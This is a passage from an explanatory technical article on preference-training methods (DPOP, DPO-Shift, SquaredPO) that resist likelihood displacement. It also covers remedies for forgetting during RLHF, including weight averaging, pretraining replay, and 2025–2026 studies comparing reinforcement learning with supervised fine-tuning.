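Adding η times this quantity to the DPO loss gives an NLL term with weight α = ηβ, plus a constant that doesn't affect training. At β = 0.1, an α of 0.09 corresponds to an η of 0.9.

On this reading, the term protects particular wordings and also makes the model cautious about answers outside the data, which gain probability when both answers in a pair lose it. But the derivation assumes the preferred answers are a sound baseline, so staying close to them isn't cautious if some of them are harmful, as in the refusal experiment.

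### Changing the weights inside the loss

Developers can also give the preferred answer more weight within the DPO loss itself. Pal and colleagues did this in 2024 with DPOP, which they introduced along with their Smaug models. As Razin and colleagues describe it, DPOP puts extra weight on the preferred answer's log-probability only while that log-probability is below its initial value. With an extra weight of λ, the quantity inside the loss becomes

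$$\beta\,\big((1+\lambda)\,\Delta^+-\Delta^-\big)\qquad\text{when }\Delta^+<0$$

In the worked example, the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 18, so the expression in brackets is 13 − 5λ. When λ exceeds 2.6, the expression is negative and the change no longer improves the objective.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead reduce the weight of the rejected answer. They multiply its log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1:

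$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta^+-f\,\Delta^-)\big)$$

DPO-Shift and DPOP are closely related, because dividing DPO-Shift's bracketed expression by f gives DPOP's, with 1 + λ = 1/f. However, DPO-Shift always applies the change, and it also reduces the effective β. The update in the worked example no longer lowers the loss when f is below 5/18 (about 0.28), which matches DPOP's threshold of λ = 2.6.

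Yang and colleagues recommend keeping f fairly close to 1. At such values, DPO-Shift weakens the pressure that causes displacement, but displacement can still lower the loss. At f = 0.75, for example, the move lowers it from 0.693 to 0.356.

They chose this range to balance two effects. Reducing f helps the preferred answer when the gradients of the two answers point in similar directions, but it slows the separation of good answers from bad ones. They measured both effects on UltraFeedback's test pairs, using a Llama 3 8B model after SFT. For 71.4% of the pairs, a small step of DPO-Shift would leave the preferred answer more likely than a step of DPO would. For 81.7%, it would widen the gap between the answers less than DPO would. They report that the method largely mitigated displacement in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, and that it can beat DPO on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers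 to multi-turn questions.

Some of the problem comes from the data. Yang and colleagues found an UltraFeedback pair in which the preferred and rejected answers were both "Female." The DPO gradient for such a pair is zero because the two log-ratios are always equal. DPO-Shift and an NLL term would both make the answer more likely, although the comparison gives no evidence that it is right.

### Displacement-resistant divergences

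Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the KL penalty from which DPO derives, and so avoid adding a term with its own weight. They replace it with a more general penalty,

$$D_f=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where f is now a function of the ratio t between an answer's new and old probabilities. The KL penalty has f(t) = t log t. This function is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37, so the penalty on a single answer is smallest when the model has cut that answer's probability by 63%. When the sum covers every possible answer, this does no harm, because lowering some answers means raising others, and the total penalty can't fall below zero.

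Pipano and colleagues prove, however, that the DPO loss also follows from a problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. Raising the probability of any other answer is then not penalised. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those in it, the best policy in that problem gives every answer in the dataset at most 37% of its original probability, including the preferred ones. To avoid this result, f must have its lowest point at t = 1 or above. They prove that this condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

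Their own choice, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Squared}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\Delta^+}{t^+}-\beta\,\frac{\Delta^-}{t^-}\right),\qquad t^{\pm}=e^{\Delta^{\pm}}$$

One variant of DPO uses a separate β for each answer, which grows as that answer becomes less likely. Pipano and colleagues argue that this strengthens the regularisation on a preferred answer when it becomes less likely, and so counteracts the drop in its probability.

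The worked example shows that this protection has limits. The term for the rejected answer grows far faster than the one for the preferred answer, so lowering both probabilities would bring the SquaredPO loss almost to zero. The smaller displacement is more likely to occur because the loss's gradient shrinks after a small change in log-probability. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, if the preferred answer keeps its probability and the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 5, the SquaredPO loss drops to 0.0006. The log-probability would have to fall by 742 for the DPO loss to reach the same value, so DPO keeps changing the probabilities for much longer.

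The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 512 other posts with the original model's. The methods compared included χPO, an earlier method that also changes the divergence. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's summaries.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
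|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

DPO got much worse with longer training, while SquaredPO's performance stayed the same. But SquaredPO's win rate was 51%, so it hardly improved on the model it started from. The researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, so it might do better with other settings. After one pass, the two methods scored almost the same on general tests, with 7.924 for SquaredPO and 7.925 for DPO on MT-Bench.

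Preferred summaries still became less likely under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. The two methods differed most in how persistent the falls were. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% also lost probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

### Preferred answers and pretraining text

Unlike the pretraining term, an NLL term on preferred answers covers only the abilities needed to answer the preference prompts. In the refusal experiment, every preferred answer responded to one of about 370 unsafe prompts, so the term could do little to protect the model's other abilities.

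An NLL term on the preferred answers protects more of a model's abilities when the preference dataset is broader. UltraFeedback's prompts include requests for a crab bisque recipe, a workout plan and the price of two birdhouses, so the term would help maintain the abilities needed to answer them.

The pretraining term would probably do little to prevent likelihood displacement. Web pages rarely show an assistant declining to write an email for a pyramid scheme, so a model could stop refusing such requests and still predict web pages as well as before. A developer who uses DPO and is worried about both problems could add both terms to the loss, with separate weights.

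## Other ways to limit forgetting, and whether the term is still needed

A pretraining term needs suitable old text and extra computation. Developers can limit forgetting without either, for example by averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, averaging did better than replaying old text on two of three groups of benchmarks, although the replay was weaker than InstructGPT's. Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than SFT, which would leave less for a pretraining term to prevent. But they used rewards that a program could check, and a later paper attributes much of the difference to the settings of the SFT runs.

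### Remedies that need no old text

Yong Lin and colleagues compared several ways to limit forgetting in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public. After SFT on chatbot conversations, they trained it to be helpful and harmless, mostly by rejection sampling instead of PPO. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and a reward model scored them. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with an ordinary next-token loss.

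They measured the alignment tax relative to the model after SFT. The losses in reading and translation described earlier, which grew as the reward rose over ten rounds, therefore don't include anything the model had lost by the end of SFT.

The remedies that used no pretraining text included:

- early stopping, which keeps the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8
- a penalty on the change in the weights, measured by the sum of either the absolute changes or their squares
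- LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two much smaller matrices
- distillation, which penalises differences between the outputs of the new model and the starting model
- model averaging, which mixes the weights of the two models after training

LoRA reduces how many numbers training can adjust. A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 9 million weights, but a rank-16 LoRA update to it has 96,000 adjustable numbers. Lin and colleagues needed rank 512 for reasonable results on the preference task when they applied LoRA to the feed-forward layers alone, but rank 16 worked well when they included the attention layers.

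Every method reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward, so a fair comparison has to measure benchmark scores at the same level of reward. Compared this way, model averaging beat nearly all the other methods.

It also beat a stronger KL penalty in PPO. Lin and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found that larger weights reduced forgetting only partly. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the model reached its highest reward.

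### Averaging the weights

If $\theta_0$ is the set of weights before RLHF and $\theta$ the set after it, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

A weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.52 at α = 0.2. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can try many values of α on a finished model.

It isn't obvious why averaging should work better than stopping early, and in the earlier two-weight model it would not. Training with β at 0.02 raises a and b equally, to 25 each. Averaging these weights with the starting point, using α = 0.1, gives 2.5 each, exactly where training with β at 0.2 ends. Early stopping and both weight penalties also keep a and b equal, so all these methods offer the same tradeoff. Any advantage of averaging must come from something the two-weight model lacks.

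Lin and colleagues suggest that a variety of features is the missing element. In their simplified theory, a model relies on several features of its input, each of which sometimes fails. One model might recognise a dog by its shape and another by its coat. The average of the two models can use both features, which are less likely to fail together. Averaging helps only if the two tasks are related enough to share features. This is most plausible in a network's lower layers, which represent words and other basic properties of text.

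To test this, they averaged about a third of the model's 26 layers at a time and kept the RLHF weights in the rest. Averaging the lowest eight layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. This result fits the explanation, but the theory describes a simple classifier, so it can only suggest why averaging works in a language model.

They then developed a version that sets a separate α for each third of the network and applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, an assistant trained with DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. For a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%, and the benchmark scores rose by about one point or less. In these two cases, averaging recovered some ability without lowering the win rate.

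Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In their formula, this gives the RLHF weights only a fifth of the total. That is surprisingly small for a model that keeps all its gains from preference training, so developers should check whether α in their code multiplies the RLHF weights or the weights from before RLHF.

### Replay against averaging

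The replay objective in the same paper has the same form as InstructGPT's, with λ in place of γ. Lin and colleagues set λ by changing how much pretraining text they added instead of multiplying the loss. They had 400 million tokens of preference-training data, so a λ of 4 meant adding 1.6 billion tokens of pretraining text. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on translation and common sense.

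They suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining data to represent every ability. They give the coverage as about 0.01% in the main text and 0.03% in an appendix. Both figures seem too low, since 1.6 billion tokens out of 1.2 trillion is 0.13%. By comparison, InstructGPT's replay covered up to 1.4% of GPT-3's training.

Low coverage could explain the result for translation if the sample contained little French. It explains the common-sense result less well, because most ordinary text draws on common sense. In Song and colleagues' puzzle experiments, the loss on pretraining text stayed almost constant even with very little replay, so coverage alone does not determine how well replay works.

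The strength of the replay may matter more. With full-length passages, InstructGPT used more than 16 tokens of old text for every token of its answers, and also multiplied the loss on the old text by a γ of 27.8. Lin and colleagues used at most four tokens of old text per token of preference data and no separate multiplier. Even InstructGPT's replay was often too weak at half its final data ratio.

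The two experiments also differ in model size and training method. OpenAI's largest model was almost 60 times the size of OpenLLaMA-3B and was trained with PPO. According to their implementation notes, Lin and colleagues ran their replay tests mainly with rejection sampling, although one sentence in the main text could mean that they used PPO.

OpenAI showed that replay recovered much of what PPO alone had lost, but did not test averaging. Lin and colleagues showed that averaging could offer a better tradeoff on some tests. These results are compatible, and a developer could use both methods, since averaging happens after training and works on any model, including one trained with a pretraining term.

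### Large models that lost little

Large models need no remedy for forgetting if they lose no abilities in RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), published by Anthropic researchers in the same year as InstructGPT, comes close to claiming that they lose none. The researchers apparently used no pretraining term. After RLHF, their smaller models did much worse on a wide variety of evaluations, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on zero-shot tests and equally well on few-shot tests.

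The difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that RLHF may have made the models better at working out what a question requires, which helps less when the prompt already contains solved examples. RLHF also improved the programming of models that the Anthropic researchers had first fine-tuned on code. They give a similar explanation, that the models presumably became better at following instructions.

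Size cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO alone considerably lowered the reading and translation scores of InstructGPT's 175B model, which was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest. The two companies used different prompts, reward models, starting models and tests, any of which could explain the different results. RLHF can evidently leave a large model's general scores intact, but developers cannot count on it.

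### Reinforcement learning against supervised training

Two papers from 2025 argue more broadly that reinforcement learning protects old abilities by itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. For comparison, they used SFT on example solutions, which for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models.

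They tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, including HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Because learning and forgetting both depend on the training settings, they trained dozens of models and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved. Benchmark scores barely changed as models learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics. On the chemistry task, the tradeoff with SFT was much the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

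*Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern for Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained them on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

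| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

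GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT in every row. SFT learned more in three of them, so its larger drop could be partly a result of learning more, at least on instruction following.

Some of the loss after SFT probably came from a change in how the models replied. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate in a test of general conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. A model that had only become less capable would still win occasionally, so the Llama model had more likely stopped answering ordinary requests normally.

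### Two explanations

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute forgetting to the KL divergence on the new task. To study this with little compute, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The new task was to classify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. A model could therefore reach full accuracy in many ways, some much closer to its old behaviour than others.

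The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, regardless of the training method. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues also checked this directly with the classifier. They calculated which correct labels lay closest to the original model's predictions and used them for SFT. The resulting model forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so SFT does not have to cause more forgetting if its examples are close to the model's original predictions.

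A pass-or-fail reward favours small changes to the model. If the original model solves a problem in 40% of attempts, the nearest policy that always solves it drops the wrong answers and makes each correct answer 2.5 times as likely. Its KL divergence from the original is −log 0.4, or 0.92. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training converges to this nearest solution. Training on example solutions from another model can move the policy much further from the original.

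Chen and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own current outputs, but they doubt that the KL divergence fully accounts for this. In their experiments, the divergence had a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. For example, when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU, SFT on the larger model's answers produced a larger divergence than SFT on its own initial answers (48.4 versus 39.3) but a smaller average drop (28.9 points versus 34.6).

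They also removed other parts of reinforcement learning one at a time. GRPO without a KL penalty forgot about as little as GRPO with one, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. REINFORCE, a simpler method, learned less than GRPO but mostly kept forgetting low. SFT on answers that the model wrote anew at the start of each pass caused little or no forgetting, while SFT on answers collected once, before training, caused a lot.

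Replay may also work better when it uses the model's own outputs. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replaying these outputs with a 10% budget cut a 7-billion-parameter model's average drop in performance on earlier tasks from 13.93 points to 0.65.

### Tests from 2026

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) present the strongest challenge to these findings in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that SFT often causes severe forgetting because researchers choose its settings to maximise performance on the new task. They reran the worst case from the table above, training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then matched GRPO's performance on MMLU with essentially no loss elsewhere, compared with a 38.5-point drop under the earlier settings.

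Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, using the model's own initial answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model improved less on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues may have succeeded because of their batch size. With 12,000 examples and batches of 128, two passes give about 190 updates. Batches of 32 would give 750, so the model could learn as much in smaller steps.

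In another experiment, on tool use, Joshi and colleagues compared two SFT runs that scored almost the same on the new task. The gentler run scored 1.03 percentage points lower on that task but kept 9.27 points more on older abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the 1.03-point gap is a difference of one question on average.

They therefore recommend choosing settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change on old ones. A run that gains 20 points on the new task but loses 10 on old ones gets a score of 10, while a run that gains 19 and loses 1 gets 18. By that measure, SFT was competitive with an on-policy method designed to reduce forgetting, though the on-policy method was less sensitive to its settings.

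The same criticism may apply to InstructGPT. OpenAI chose the learning rate of its 175B models using human ratings, which don't measure lost translation or reading ability. A lower learning rate during PPO might have preserved more of these abilities, perhaps with slightly lower ratings.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also supports the view that SFT is riskier, but reports that the damage depends on how well the example solutions match the model that learns from them. Solutions written by one Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma 3 than in a second Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark outside the training domain, the second Qwen model even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

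Style may be part of the mismatch. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each correct answer in several ways. If the training examples always use the same one, learning that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on older tasks, even though every example is correct.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model used in *RL's Razor*. Circuits are groups of components that together carry out a task. SFT on science questions disrupted more of them than reinforcement learning did, but the model learned more slowly with reinforcement learning. The KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting in this study either.

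Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when robot-control models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning, and severe forgetting when SFT replaced it. But reinforcement learning was only one of several ingredients, and removing any of them caused catastrophic forgetting. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues (2022) removed the KL penalty and training collapsed after some initial progress. They attributed the collapse to forgetting.

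### Why a learned reward may be different

Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* tested long training against a reward model learned from human preferences, the situation that led OpenAI to add the pretraining term. A pass-or-fail reward treats all correct answers alike, so once the model gets every attempt at a problem right, the reward produces no further GRPO updates on that problem.

A reward model, by contrast, gives almost every answer a different score. Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward gives only the highest-scoring answer. If the original model assigned that answer a log-probability of −50, the divergence is 50, compared with 0.92 in the pass-or-fail example. Real training stops well before this point, but the reward still moves the policy towards it. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting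 when the new behaviour started far from its target.

Training on the model's own outputs did not prevent an alignment tax in the experiments that used learned rewards. PPO trains the model on its own answers, and OpenAI added a KL penalty, yet the 175B PPO model scored well below the separately trained SFT model on few-shot translation. Lin and colleagues used rejection sampling, which also trained the model on its own new answers in each round. This is much like the version of SFT that caused little forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*, but the model still got worse at reading and translation.

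Chen and colleagues also trained for fewer updates. For MMLU, they used 12,000 prompts, five answers to each and two passes, or 120,000 answers in all. With batches of 128, that makes at most about 940 updates, compared with about 4,000 for InstructGPT.

Their language models, like those in *RL's Razor*, were also finished assistants when the experiments began, so any abilities they had lost while learning to answer requests were already missing from the baseline. The experiments show that further training on a narrow task can be nearly harmless, but they do not establish that turning a pretrained model into an assistant would be.

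The two papers also leave closed-book recall untested. The nearest tests they include are MMLU and, in *RL's Razor*, TruthfulQA, and neither measures it.
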